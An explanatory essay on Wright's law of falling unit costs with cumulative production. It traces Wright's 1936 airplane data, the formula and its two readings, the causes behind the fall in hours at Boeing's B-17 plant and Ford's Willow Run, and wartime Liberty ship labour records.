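# Wright's law: how unit costs fall with cumulative production, and what the law leaves out

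## Wright's 1936 airplane study and the arithmetic of the law

Wright's law is an empirical rule that the cost of making one more unit of a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20, the second unit costs 80% as much as the first, the fourth costs 80% as much as the second, and so on. The law is named after Theodore Paul Wright, an American aeronautical engineer who published it in 1936 to describe the labour needed to build airplanes. Aircraft factories used it to plan production during the Second World War. Business consultants later extended it from labour hours to the full cost and price of a product, and forecasters now apply it to whole technologies, such as solar modules.

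Economists call the total number of units made since production began cumulative production, or experience. If producing more units causes costs to fall, a firm can buy a cost advantage by building early and in volume, and a government can do the same for an industry. If costs fall for some other reason and buyers respond to the lower price by buying more, the plotted curve can look just the same, but the early spending will not have bought that advantage. Costs can also fall because engineers replace a design with a better one, but Wright's curve was about a factory learning to make the same design with less effort.

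### Wright's data

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation when his article "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" appeared in the *Journal of the Aeronautical Sciences*. Carmakers had shown that mass production could lower prices, but airplanes were still nearly handmade, and people in the industry wondered whether ordinary families might one day own them. Time's *Aeronautics*, a New Deal-era report on a federal official's hopes for a $700 private plane, put the previous year's production at 549 planes and found little worth buying for under $2,000. In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina thinks that the mass-produced car and the dream of a family airplane led Wright to plot cost against quantity.

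Wright started work on the curve in 1922, according to his own statement, quoted by Billon (1960) in *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting*. He first drew a curve for labour through "two or three points" from earlier production of the same model in differing quantities. He used the curve for estimating and corrected it over the years as more figures came in.

Wright's first curve was more an estimator's working assumption than a finding, because a straight line will pass through any two points and a third barely tests it. The later evidence was still thin. According to Mishina, after years of collecting, one of Wright's two series stopped short of 150 airplanes and the other short of 40. That is about seven doublings from the first airplane in the longer series and five in the shorter. Mishina adds that the only justification for the curve's mathematical form was that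 it was easy to calculate with and was later found to fit well.

Wright may not have been the first to notice the pattern. According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, the idea that organisations, like individuals, improve along a curve was part of military procurement and scheduling at least a decade before the 1936 paper. Two later writers credited Leslie McDill, who in 1925 commanded McCook Field near Dayton, Ohio, a predecessor of Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. One of them dated McDill's conclusion to about 1932 and described it in terms very close to Wright's, with average labour per airplane falling to 80 per cent of its previous level when the quantity doubles. Billon, who reports both claims, found no source for either. McDill published nothing on the matter, so the size of his contribution is unknown.

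### The formula

In modern notation the law reads

c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

where c(1) is the cost of the first unit, c(n) the cost of the nth, and b a positive number, the learning exponent, that sets how fast cost falls. The cost may be in labour hours or in money; Wright's best-known curve was in labour hours. To see where the constant percentage comes from, divide the cost at 2n by the cost at n:

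c(2n) / c(n) = (2n)^(−b) / n^(−b) = 2^(−b)

Doubling the total number of airplanes built multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether a factory has built five or five thousand, because n cancels when we divide the cost at 2n by the cost at n. This factor is the progress ratio, the share of the cost that remains after a doubling. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the share that disappears. Wright's labour data gave b = 0.322, so the progress ratio is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20 per cent. Taking logarithms recovers the exponent from a measured progress ratio: b = −log 0.80 / log 2 = 0.322.

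Estimators call this an "80 per cent curve" and call the 80 per cent its "slope". These terms mislead newcomers. A 90 per cent curve means slower progress than an 80 per cent curve, although it sounds faster, and neither percentage is a slope in the mathematical sense.

The mathematician's slope appears when the formula goes onto logarithmic paper. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log c(n) = log c(1) − b × log n

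which is the equation of a straight line that falls by b for every unit it moves to the right. The geometry is easy to picture without the algebra. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the gap between 1 and 2 is as wide as the gap between 50 and 100. With such a scale on both axes, every doubling of production is the same step to the right and every 20 per cent cut is the same step down, and a path made of identical steps is straight. On ordinary axes the same data plunge at first and then seem to level off, which can persuade a factory manager that improvement has stopped when the percentage per doubling has not changed at all.

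Suppose the first airplane takes 100,000 hours of labour and the learning rate is 20 per cent. The second takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. For the hundredth, 100^(−0.322) is about 0.227, so it takes about 22,700 hours. Most of the saving comes early. The first 20 per cent cut saves 20,000 hours and requires only one more airplane. The cut from about 26,200 hours at the 64th airplane to 21,000 at the 128th requires 64 more. The next 20 per cent cut requires another 128 airplanes, and the one after that another 256.

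At a steady output of one airplane a week, those last three cuts would take a little over one year, then about two and a half years, then nearly five. Cost falls more slowly over time unless the rate of output keeps rising. If output grows exponentially, cumulative production doubles at regular intervals and cost falls by a constant percentage per year, so a rival law based only on time can often fit the same data.

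The result is sensitive to the progress ratio. With the same 100,000 hours for the first airplane, a 90 per cent curve gives about 49,700 hours for the hundredth, and a 70 per cent curve gives about 9,400. An error of ten points in the progress ratio makes the estimate for the hundredth airplane wrong by a factor of more than two.

The formula also implies that cost approaches zero as n grows, and dos Reis, in *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, records that critics have objected to this. The objection has little practical force for airplanes, because on the 80 per cent curve just described, a factory would have to build more than three quadrillion of them before one took a single hour. It matters more for goods that factories make by the billion, and whenever some part of the cost does not fall.

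Wright drew separate curves for the components of an airplane's cost, which fall at different rates. Raw material followed a 95 per cent curve, much flatter than the one for labour. Purchased material, meaning items that other firms had already worked on, fell somewhat faster, at roughly 90 per cent, according to Billon because it contains more labour. Materials got cheaper because workers wasted less when cutting them, the firm bought in larger lots, and its suppliers improved. Waste was about 40 per cent of the cost of purchased material over the first five airplanes, 25 or 30 per cent in quantities of twenty-five to fifty, and 20 per cent in a quantity of one hundred. Overhead per airplane also fell.

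When these costs are added together, the total no longer follows a single straight line. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, notes that Wright's curve for total cost changed its slope at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 airplanes. None of Wright's series reached 150 airplanes, so the bends at 1,000 and 10,000 come from his projection to mass production. Harold Asher explained in a 1956 study, which Colasuonno summarises, that the total should bend because a sum of several power laws is itself a power law only if all of them have the same exponent.

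In an invented example, the first airplane costs $100, half of it for labour on an 80 per cent curve and half for raw material on a 95 per cent curve. The second costs $40 for labour plus $47.50 for material, or 87.5 per cent of the first. After ten doublings, labour costs about $5 and material about $30. Because material now makes up most of the cost, the eleventh doubling cuts the total by only 7 per cent. A forecaster who fitted a line to total cost over the first few doublings would overestimate the later savings.

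### The next airplane or the average airplane

So far c(n) has meant the cost of the nth airplane. On another reading of the law, it is the average cost of all the airplanes built so far that falls by 20 per cent per doubling. Scholars disagree about which Wright meant. Mishina thinks Wright was estimating the cost of the Nth airplane, because Wright labelled his horizontal axis N. According to most other accounts, he plotted the cumulative average.

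Wright's 80 per cent almost certainly applies to the cumulative average labour cost. In a passage that Billon reproduces, Wright explained that multiplying the average labour cost for any quantity by 80 per cent gives "the average labor cost for a quantity of twice that number of airplanes". The cumulative average also suits the job he was doing, since a manufacturer quoting for an order of fifty airplanes needs the cost of all fifty more than the cost of the fiftieth.

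The two readings use the same formula but give quite different answers. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page from the cost-estimating guide of the US Government Accountability Office, illustrates the averaging version with a 90 per cent curve. If the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. For the 100,000-hour airplane, the averaging version gives an average of 80,000 hours across the first two airplanes, or 160,000 hours in total. Since the first takes 100,000 hours, the second takes only 60,000.

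If the first n airplanes take an average of c(1) × n^(−b) hours each, they take c(1) × n^(1−b) hours in total. The nth airplane's own hours are the difference between the totals for n and n − 1 airplanes. For all but the earliest airplanes, that difference is very nearly (1 − b) times the average, or about 68 per cent of it when b = 0.322.

| Airplane (n) | Law applied to each unit: hours for the nth | Same: average of the first n | Law applied to the average: hours for the nth | Same: average of the first n |
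|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 64,000 | 78,600 | 45,400 | 64,000 |
| 100 | 22,700 | 32,700 | 15,400 | 22,700 |

For an order of a hundred airplanes, the unit version gives about 3.27 million hours of labour and the averaging version about 2.27 million. Both parties to a contract could agree on "an 80 per cent curve" and on the hours for the first airplane, and their estimates of total labour could still differ by nearly a million hours.

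The unit version came from J. R. Crawford, who studied about two hundred jobs in airframe production and found that the constant percentage held for the hours of individual airplanes. Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues, in *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?*, report that American defence cost analysts now use Crawford's version more often, though the GAO guide still sets out both. Harris (1963) also found support for the unit version in British aero-engine production, where the logarithmic curve fitted the actual hours per engine better than the cumulative averages.

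Unit figures are also preferable statistically, because a cumulative average smooths out rough data. The average includes every earlier airplane, so it changes very little if the hundredth takes twice the expected hours. Billon tested the averaging version of the law on 54 products from three manufacturers in the American Midwest. In 50 of them, the correlation with a straight line on log-log paper exceeded 0.90, though some of that straightness comes from the averaging.

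In the same study, most products at Billon's three firms followed the curve even though the firms did not use it for planning. This counts against the sceptics' suggestion that airframe makers produced the curve themselves, with managers setting labour hours from it and workers then meeting those targets. The learning rate varied so much, even between models of one basic product in one firm, that past models were a poor guide to the next. Billon concluded that the curve becomes useful for forecasting only after a factory has built enough units to show its own slope.

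### Why the hours fell

Thompson points out that Wright did not call his result a learning curve. That was a psychologists' term, and they had been drawing such curves for individuals since William Bryan's studies of people learning telegraph code in the 1890s. Practice was only one of Wright's explanations for the fall in costs.

Wright began with the improving proficiency of the workman, and dos Reis reports that he thought this effect especially noticeable in assembly. He also mentioned "less changes to disconcert the workman". He pointed out that larger quantities spread the setup time for a machine or a fixture (the device that holds a part in place) over more pieces. He argued that larger quantities also justify more tooling and more standard procedures, which save labour directly and let the firm use less-skilled workers.

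Not all of this counts as learning. Economists reserve the term economies of scale for savings that come from a higher rate of output and disappear when output falls back. Savings from learning should last at least as long as people remember what they learned. Set-up time shows the difference most clearly. If preparing a machine takes 600 hours and the shop then makes parts for ten airplanes, set-up adds 60 hours per airplane. If the shop makes parts for thirty, set-up adds 20. This reduction involves no learning, and if the next batch is again for ten, the figure returns to 60 no matter how long the factory has been in business.

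Tooling is less clear-cut. Jigs and presses stay in the plant when output drops, so the saving remains. Yet a firm with no experience could install the same tools before building its first airplane if the order were large enough to pay for them. Colasuonno cites a Boeing study, which concluded that heavy planning and tooling in advance lowers the hours for the first unit and leaves less to improve afterwards, flattening the curve. Two equally competent plants could therefore show different learning rates because one bought its tools earlier.

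A curve of labour hours also leaves out the cost of tools. Carr, an aircraft-industry writer whom Colasuonno also cites, described two competing manufacturers with almost identical overall costs. One spent little on tools and used many hours of expensive labour, while the other spent heavily on tools and needed about 20 per cent less labour. A comparison of labour hours alone would have made the second firm look well ahead. Similarly, when a single firm moves gradually from hand work to tooling, its labour hours fall, but part of that fall is only a shift in spending from labour to tools.

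Thompson counts three explanations in Wright's paper and judges that only one is unambiguously a source of organisational learning. The other two are equally consistent with organisational learning and ordinary economies of scale. This seems right, and it matters for all later work based on the curve, because a fall in hours that comes from large batches gives no lasting advantage to whoever produced first.

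Mishina makes a similar complaint from the history of economics, that Adam Smith had already given much the same explanation in 1776. Smith described a pin factory in which ten workers divided the work into about eighteen operations and made 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, when a man working alone could not have made twenty. He attributed this to greater dexterity, time saved by not switching between kinds of work, and machines that let one man do the work of many. Wright's list is almost the same. But Smith was explaining the effect of a high rate of output, not of the cumulative output that Wright plotted on his horizontal axis.

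Mishina suspects that Wright didn't care much about the difference between cumulative production and the rate of output, and adds that Wright hardly had a choice, because factories built airplanes so slowly and in such small numbers that output per week or month was awkward to measure. Later investigators with better data have faced a harder problem. Cumulative production is the sum of output over time, so in a growing factory both rise together. If output has grown exponentially at a fixed rate for a long time, the cumulative total is a constant multiple of current output. Plotting cost against each on log-log paper then gives parallel lines, and no statistical method can determine from those figures alone which of the two brought the cost down. Telling them apart requires a factory whose output fell while its cumulative production kept growing, or a close look at what changed on the shop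 floor.

Defence analysts have tried an equation in which unit cost depends on both the cumulative number built and the production rate, each raised to its own power. Ahern and colleagues compared this with the ordinary curve on 68 US Air Force aircraft programmes. Including the rate reduced the typical error of the fitted costs by about 10 per cent on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 19 per cent. This is some evidence that scale matters alongside experience, but it is weaker than it looks, because the programmes had only about eight production lots each and Ahern and colleagues measured error on the same lots they had used to fit the equations. An extra adjustable number will usually improve a fit under those conditions, whether or not the rate has any effect.

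Even the decline that comes from learning may not all be due to workers getting better at their tasks. Billon reviewed psychologists' studies of single workers. Most of the psychologists agreed that a person's output levels off after some weeks on a task, though a few disputed this. Factory curves, however, kept falling after thousands of units. Billon inferred that workers' practice accounts for much of the steep early drop, and that later gains have to come mainly from management and engineering, through clearer drawings, better methods, and parts that arrive when the assembly line needs them. The formula doesn't separate these causes. Its only variable is n, so b includes the effects of everything that happened in the factory while n was growing.

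### The unchanged airplane

Besides quantity, Wright discussed how cost is affected by the airplane's design, its size, the tooling, and engineering changes that interrupt production. A simpler design with fewer parts is cheaper to build. A larger airplane also has some advantage, because the number of parts grows more slowly than the size and the parts are easier to handle. Wright treated these savings under separate headings from the effect of quantity.

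Colasuonno reports that Wright assumed no major changes during construction for his quantity curve. A change costs more than the new part or the redrawn plan, because work in the shop stops while people adjust. Wright treated such changes as disturbances that raised hours above the curve.

Wright's curve assumes that the design stays essentially the same, which is in some tension with his explanation of why hours fall. One reason he gave was that design changes become less frequent as production continues. Early airplanes need corrections that later ones don't, so part of the measured improvement comes from the design not being quite fixed at the start.

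Later estimators had to handle airplanes that did change. Asher, in the study Colasuonno summarises, warned that two models rarely go through the same number of changes, which makes comparison of their curves doubtful. A wholly new model raises a more basic difficulty, because estimators have to decide where n starts when a factory has, for example, built five hundred similar airplanes but none of the new model.

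The Stanford Research Institute proposed replacing n with n + B, where B is the amount of experience carried over from earlier products, expressed as a number of airplanes. If B is 4, the new model's first airplane takes as many hours as a beginner's fifth, which on an 80 per cent curve is about 60 per cent of the hours for a beginner's first. According to one writer whom Colasuonno cites, the institute stopped using the formula because nobody could settle the right value of B for programmes then under way. Wright did not need B, because his curve described one airplane built in growing quantity and he counted a redesign along the way as an interruption.

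## The B-17 bomber at Boeing's Seattle plant

During the Second World War, American factories built thousands of some aircraft models, far longer runs than Wright had data on, and reported their labour hours to the government every month. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, turned to these records in 1948 to estimate the costs of rival weapon systems. In *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*, Alchian (1963) recalls that the data made obvious the "potentially embarrassing error" of relating cost to the rate of output while ignoring the quantity built. Armen Alchian had finished the paper by 1949, but his sources were classified and it stayed unpublished for fourteen years.

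The rule of thumb under test was the 80 per cent curve. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* also calls it the "minus one-third curve", because an exponent of minus one-third leaves 79 per cent of the hours after cumulative output doubles. Alchian studied 22 airframe factories. According to Colasuonno, predictions of the hours for the first 1,000 airplanes were off by 25 per cent on average when the curve was averaged over the whole industry or over one type of airplane, such as bombers. They were off by 22 per cent when the curve was fitted to the manufacturer's own past performance. On a programme of 20 million hours, a 22 per cent error is more than 4 million hours. Alchian saw no sign that hours were about to stop falling, though he could not rule it out for much longer production runs.

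Part of the trouble may be that the line is not straight. Asher's RAND study, *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* (1956), found, in Colasuonno's summary, that extending a straight line from the 100th airplane to the 1,000th could give an error of more than 25 per cent, while extending it from the 600th caused little error. Asher suspected that many wartime curves looked straight only because the industry was moving from small batches to mass production and kept introducing new methods before the gains from the old ones ran out. Estimates have not become much more accurate since. Johnstone's *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (2022) quotes a later finding that analysts who use early production lots to predict later ones are off by about 25 per cent either way, even under the best conditions.

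Errors of this size suggest that hours depend on something besides cumulative production, but a curve fitted to 22 factories cannot show what it is. Mishina looked for it by studying what had happened inside one of the 22, Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle.

### Three years of falling hours

Plant No. 2 built the B-17, a four-engined bomber known as the Flying Fortress. The plant is a good case for studying Wright's law because it had virtually one product and one customer, and the programme was too short for general technical progress to explain much of the fall in unit costs. The design was also nearly fixed. Boeing made only 134 of the early versions, which were still changing in basic ways. It settled the basic design with the B-17E, and the later F and G versions differed mainly in added armament. Boeing built 6,847 airplanes of these three versions and treated them internally as one model.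 The Air Materiel Command, the army's aircraft procurement branch, also compiled a detailed report in 1946 from interviews with Boeing's staff.

The first five bombers, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours per airframe, or about 71 years of one person's work. Direct labour is the work of making and assembling the airframe, excluding planning and supervision. By January 1943 the figure was 35,400 hours, and a year later it was 18,600, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. It reached its lowest point, 15,316 hours, in August 1944. Monthly deliveries had peaked at 362 in March of that year. Boeing was cutting B-17 output to make room for a larger bomber, the B-29, and hours rose again. The hundred B-17s delivered in December 1944 took 21,357 hours each.

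Mishina first fitted Wright's law in the usual way, with hours per airframe against cumulative production. The learning exponent is 0.472, which gives a learning rate of 27.9 per cent, and the line accounts for about 92 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of hours. But if the law were right apart from random disturbances, the monthly errors should scatter on both sides of the line in no particular order. Mishina found that they follow a pattern, especially in 1944. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which checks whether each error resembles the one before, is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated and falls towards 0 when they are similar. Here it is 1.11, so the equation was missing some influence that changed gradually from month to month.

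### Equipment, outside experience, design and skill

Investment in new plant and machinery does not fit the timing of the fall in hours per airframe. Boeing enlarged the building in stages, set up a tooling department in 1940 and ordered hydraulic presses, steel jigs and some 70,000 dies and fixtures. It had 69 per cent of its wartime investment in place by the end of 1941 and 96 per cent a year later. Yet hours per airframe nearly halved during 1943, when Boeing added little beyond some small feeder plants, a cafeteria, offices and a wind tunnel. It had planned for a capacity of 75 airplanes a month and eventually delivered almost five times as many. Larger batches, one of Wright's explanations, do not fit the timing either, because Boeing's standard batch jumped from 100 airframes to 200 while hours fell smoothly.

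This argument is much stronger for the later years than for the first months. The economist Ross Thomson, whose comment accompanies Mishina's study, points out that labour productivity grew by 14 per cent a month until mid-1942, while new equipment was still coming into use, and by 4 per cent a month afterwards. Growth of 14 per cent a month cuts the hours needed per airframe by more than two-thirds in nine months. Boeing therefore made most of its savings in labour hours when machinery and mass-production methods could have been responsible.

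Mishina also considers whether Boeing had learned from experience elsewhere. In the 25 years before the war it had built only some 2,100 airplanes, most of them smaller and not made of metal. Mishina maintains that when Douglas and Vega began building B-17s under licence, Boeing's Seattle plant taught them but learned nothing from them. However, Johnstone (2022), in *Second Source Manufacturing*, describes a joint committee of the three companies. When Douglas, Vega or one of their suppliers found a simpler design or a cheaper material, the committee recommended it to all three. Thomson adds that Boeing probably also learned from the makers of its machine tools and from firms that had trained people to make interchangeable parts.

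The two newcomers, Douglas and Vega, also fit Wright's law poorly in another way. By Johnstone's estimate, Vega's first B-17 took about as many hours per pound of airframe as Seattle's 457th. Douglas's best figure was 0.51 hours per pound and Vega's was 0.52, compared with 0.63 for Seattle, although each had built fewer than half as many B-17s as Seattle. Evidently they benefited from much of Seattle's experience, and a plant's own cumulative production was a poor measure of how efficiently it could build.

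A design that was easier to build would also have saved labour. Boeing made 1,549 engineering changes to the three main versions, but Mishina finds that few were meant to simplify manufacture. Most responded to complaints from aircrews, and they usually gave the factory more to install. Quality does not seem to have suffered, since army inspectors checked every airplane and the B-17 became known for getting home despite heavy damage. The committee's simplified designs presumably saved some labour, but they had to offset the work of installing more and more guns and equipment.

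The recorded hours include those of subcontractors, so the fall in hours did not come simply from Boeing handing work to others. Mishina puts the subcontracted share at between 28 and 33 per cent, whereas *The Production Record* puts it above 40 per cent in 1943. If the hours were calculated using a share of 29 per cent but the true share was 40, the true hours would be about 18 per cent higher, which is a small difference compared with a ninefold fall.

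The remaining explanation is the skill of the workers, which is what most people think of when they hear "learning curve". Boeing raised the number of direct workers from 9,972 to 21,083 in the six months after August 1941. After that, departures matched or exceeded hiring, and the number stayed around 17,000. Many of the experienced craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors. Boeing lowered its hiring standards and began to hire women, whose number rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944. As a result, most of the workers had been in a factory for a year or two when Plant No. 2 performed best. Individual workers no doubt got faster in their first weeks, but a workforce that keeps losing its experienced members cannot accumulate three years of practice. Mishina concludes that the lasting improvement was not in the skill of individual workers, as researchers later found in a modern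 car plant.

### Faster flow through the same building

Direct workers spend a good deal of their paid time on things other than productive work, such as moving materials, inspecting parts, correcting mistakes, and waiting for parts or instructions. Mishina argues that Boeing achieved most of its savings in hours by cutting this nonproductive time.

Assembly took about 80 per cent of direct labour hours, and a substantial part of that time went on reworking parts that did not fit. Boeing's superintendent of tooling described a worker who, when the proper machine broke down, used a hand tool to keep to the schedule. The parts came out slightly wrong and caused problems later in production. Boeing reduced such errors with templates, production drawings that showed each step, and stricter procedures for developing tools.

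Boeing also built the B-17E as about fifty subassemblies, such as a forward fuselage or an inboard wing, each in its own section of the floor. As scheduled output rose, it split these into smaller pieces so that more people could work on one airplane at once without getting in each other's way. Overhead cranes carried the finished pieces from section to section. Because a piece could not stay hanging from a crane, a section could send it on only when the next section had an empty jig, the frame that holds a piece during assembly. A delay in one section soon showed as a gap in the line, and managers had to get the right parts to the right place on time.

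The number of unfinished airplanes in a building equals the number completed per month multiplied by the months each one spends inside. A B-17 spent an average of 1.48 months in Plant No. 2 in late 1942, 0.88 months in 1943 and 0.48 months in 1944. At 300 completions a month, the plant would have needed room for 444 unfinished airplanes at the late 1942 pace, but only 144 at the 1944 pace. By shortening the time each airplane spent inside, Boeing far exceeded the plant's planned capacity without a bigger building.

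This coordination needed people whose time does not count as direct labour. The purchasing staff who followed up suppliers' work grew from six to 130. Production planning and control grew from 200 people in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, although the 1945 figure includes work on the B-29. The curve for direct labour therefore overstates the saving in total labour, but not by much, because a few thousand planners could offset only a small part of an 89 per cent reduction in the hours of a far larger workforce.

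Mishina supports the production-system explanation partly by eliminating the alternatives and partly with these descriptions of the shop floor. Thomson finds it plausible but incomplete, because it shows that the managers succeeded but doesn't explain how they learned to. Every manufacturer would like to get more out of the same workers and machines, but few have done so as quickly as Boeing.

### Ford's different route at Willow Run

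Ford took the opposite approach to building a similar bomber, the Consolidated B-24. In 1940 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of manufacturing, visited Consolidated's plant in San Diego and found men assembling airplanes outdoors on a steel fixture. The sun bent the fixture out of shape, so no two airplanes came out alike. Overnight he sketched a factory based on automobile production methods. Ford built it at Willow Run, Michigan, with heavy permanent dies, elaborate fixtures and moving conveyors.

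Boeing had kept its building as open as possible and relied on procedures, whereas Ford tried to build the knowledge of how to make a bomber into its machinery. That required exact instructions, which Consolidated did not have; its craftsmen had been settling discrepancies between drawings as they worked. Johnstone recounts that Ford had to redo 30,000 drawings and used only about 11,000 of the 21,000 jigs and fixtures it built, because the rest followed faulty drawings or became obsolete when the design changed. Willow Run delivered its first bomber in September 1942, after San Diego had already built 680. By Johnstone's measure, none of San Diego's experience carried over to Willow Run, whose first lot took 21.25 hours per pound.

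The same plant later used the fewest labour hours per pound of the five that built the B-24. Its best figure was 0.16, about a third of San Diego's best. In April 1944 it completed 453 airplanes in 468 working hours, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, The Henry Ford museum's account of the factory.

Mishina doesn't regard Ford's improvement at Willow Run as the kind of learning he found in Seattle. In his view, Ford designed a process for a very large output and then spent a long time getting it to work, and improvement would stop once the process reached its designed efficiency. This distinction depends on a narrow use of the word "learning", since Ford's staff had to discover which drawings and fixtures were wrong. But the difference he describes is hard to see in a progress curve. Johnstone's fitted progress ratios are 72 per cent for Seattle and 71 per cent for Willow Run, so on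 the usual plot the two factories improved at practically the same rate, although Seattle kept reorganising the flow of work while Willow Run was correcting a fixed installation.

### Experience as time, total output or peak output

If cumulative production is only a stand-in for experience, other stand-ins may do better. Mishina compared three, allowing in each case for the current rate of output and for the amount of capital per hour of labour:

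- Elapsed time grows every month whatever the plant produces. Mishina calls this "learning by thinking".
- Cumulative output grows with every airplane, including the thousandth repetition of a familiar month's work. This is learning by doing, the usual reading of Wright's law.
- The highest monthly output so far grows only when the plant beats its own record, and never falls. Mishina calls this "learning by stretching", because a plant has to reorganise in order to produce at a rate it has not reached before.

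With the last measure, and with a correction for errors that run together, Mishina's equation is

hours per airframe = A × k^(−0.735) × X^(−0.266) × Z^(−0.524)

where A is a constant, k is capital per hour of labour, X is the current month's output and Z is the highest monthly output so far. Suppose a plant that has just set a record doubles its output, and k stays the same. X and Z both double, so an airframe that took 10,000 hours now takes about 5,780. If output then drops back to the old level, X halves but Z does not, and hours rise only to about 6,950. The plant has lost its economies of scale and kept what it learned.

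Scale is a large part of this result. Mishina estimates that the growth in monthly output between September 1941 and August 1944 would by itself have cut hours by 65 per cent, and that the growth in the record would by itself have cut them by 77.5 per cent. In recounting the plant's history, Mishina dismisses scale in the form of building size, capacity and batches, but the equation still includes monthly output, which is also a measure of scale.

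The three measures fit the data almost equally well. Elapsed time accounts for 98.1 per cent of the variation, peak output for 97.8 and cumulative output for 96.9. Mishina chose between them by looking at the errors. With time or cumulative output, the equation predicts too few hours whenever the real hours stop falling, and the Durbin-Watson statistic is below 1. With peak output it is 1.30, which is inconclusive in the standard test rather than a clear failure. When Mishina put cumulative and peak output into the same equation, the exponent on cumulative output shrank to 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

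Nearly all the power of this test comes from the last nine months. Output rose until March 1944, so current monthly output and record monthly output had a correlation of 0.996. After March, output fell, the record stayed the same and cumulative production kept growing. Unit labor hours eventually rose, and a measure that stays flat can fit that rise more easily than one that keeps growing.

But hours per plane kept falling after monthly output peaked at 362. They reached their minimum five months later, in August 1944, when output had already dropped to about 260. By Mishina's exponent for monthly output, that drop alone should have raised hours by about 9 per cent. Hours also fell for some other wartime products while their output declined. Thomson noticed this too, and suggests that a plant can learn without setting a new output record.

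Cause and effect are also hard to separate here. Because the number of direct workers stayed near 17,000, Boeing could deliver many more airplanes only by spending fewer hours on each. Any improvement that saved labour, whatever its origin, would then tend to push monthly output to a new record. Mishina makes much the same point against economies of scale, arguing that high output resulted from efficiency rather than causing it. The argument applies equally to the highest output so far.

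One way around this problem is to look for changes in orders that were unrelated to a plant's efficiency. Ilzetzki (2024) did this for American wartime aircraft production in *Learning by Necessity*, using shifts in demand between airplanes with different strategic roles. Larger orders raised productivity, mainly in plants already short of capacity, which responded by improving their methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism. This supports the idea that pressure on capacity makes factories improve, but it does not show that the record month is the right measure of what they have learned.

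### The conversion to the B-29

Boeing began converting Plant No. 2 to the B-29 in April 1944, the month after B-17 output peaked, so the conversion overlapped with the entire cutback. The disruption could have raised hours even while people were still getting better at building B-17s. Mishina acknowledges this possibility in a footnote but attributes the rise, at least during 1944, to the loss of scale.

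Between August and December, monthly output fell from about 260 airplanes to 100. Mishina's exponent implies that this drop should have raised hours per airplane by about 29 per cent, but they rose by 39 per cent. Disruption from the conversion could explain the difference, and its effect may have been larger, because Mishina estimated the exponent partly from these same months. If the conversion raised hours while output was falling, the equation would have attributed some of that increase to lost scale. The capital figures for the period are also partly guesswork, because Mishina assumed that the capital devoted to the B-17 declined in a straight line from April 1944 to zero in May 1945.

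Mishina's comparison with Willow Run also casts doubt on lower output as the sole cause of the 39 per cent rise in hours. He describes Plant No. 2 as flexible enough to run at widely different rates without drastic changes in efficiency. If the B-29 was responsible for much of the rise, the case against cumulative output loses most of its force, since hours had fallen as cumulative output grew until August. The evidence about equipment and the changing workforce comes mostly from 1942 and 1943, before the conversion began.

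## Liberty ships and the part played by new equipment and lower quality

The Liberty ship was a plain, slow cargo vessel, 441 feet long, that American yards built from 1941. The U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1945* (1945) lists 2 deliveries in 1941, 542 in 1942 and 1,232 in 1943. By the end of June 1945 the total was 2,587.

Sixteen yards built the same Liberty ship design, starting at different dates, and kept records of their labour hours, whereas Boeing's Seattle plant is a single case. Many of the yards' workers and managers had never built a ship. These conditions made the programme a favourite test of learning by doing. The economist Robert Lucas called its records "the best evidence I know of" on productivity growth at work and praised "the cleanness of the experiment". Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, quotes both remarks but argues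 that the experiment was far from clean.

Shipyards did much of the work away from the ways, the berths where hulls are assembled and launched. Welders joined steel plates into large sections in a prefabrication area further inland, and cranes lifted the sections onto the hull. This freed each way sooner for the next ship. It also saved labour, because a crew on open ground could turn a plate to the easiest position for welding or use an automatic welding machine. Crane capacity limited the size of the sections.

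### Hours per ship

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945) gives the labor hours for 2,404 Liberty ships delivered by October 1944. The average was 604,000 hours, but one ship took 3,159,000 and another 219,000. The first ten ships from every yard averaged 1,310,000 hours, while the ships numbered 291 to 300 averaged 384,000, or 29.3 per cent as many.

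This exaggerates the improvement. Only four yards reached a three-hundredth ship, and they had needed fewer hours than the average yard from the start. Their own first ten ships averaged about 1,043,000 hours, so their hours fell to 37 per cent of the starting level. The Bureau identified the yards only by letter:

| Average hours per ship | Yard A | Yard B | Yard C | Yard D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
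| Ships 1–10 | 1,024,000 | 1,009,000 | 899,000 | 1,241,000 |
| Ships 91–100 | 616,000 | 544,000 | 437,000 | 515,000 |
| Ships 191–200 | 515,000 | 301,000 | 348,000 | 421,000 |
| Ships 291–300 | 485,000 | 275,000 | 327,000 | 448,000 |

If these falls followed power laws, the learning rates were roughly 12 per cent at Yard A, 15 per cent at Yards C and D, and 19 per cent at Yard B. Allan Searle, whose 1945 article brought the shipyard records to economists' attention, found rates between 12 and 24 per cent. His tables cover 2,458 Liberty ships, according to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021), who reuse the tables in a larger wartime sample.

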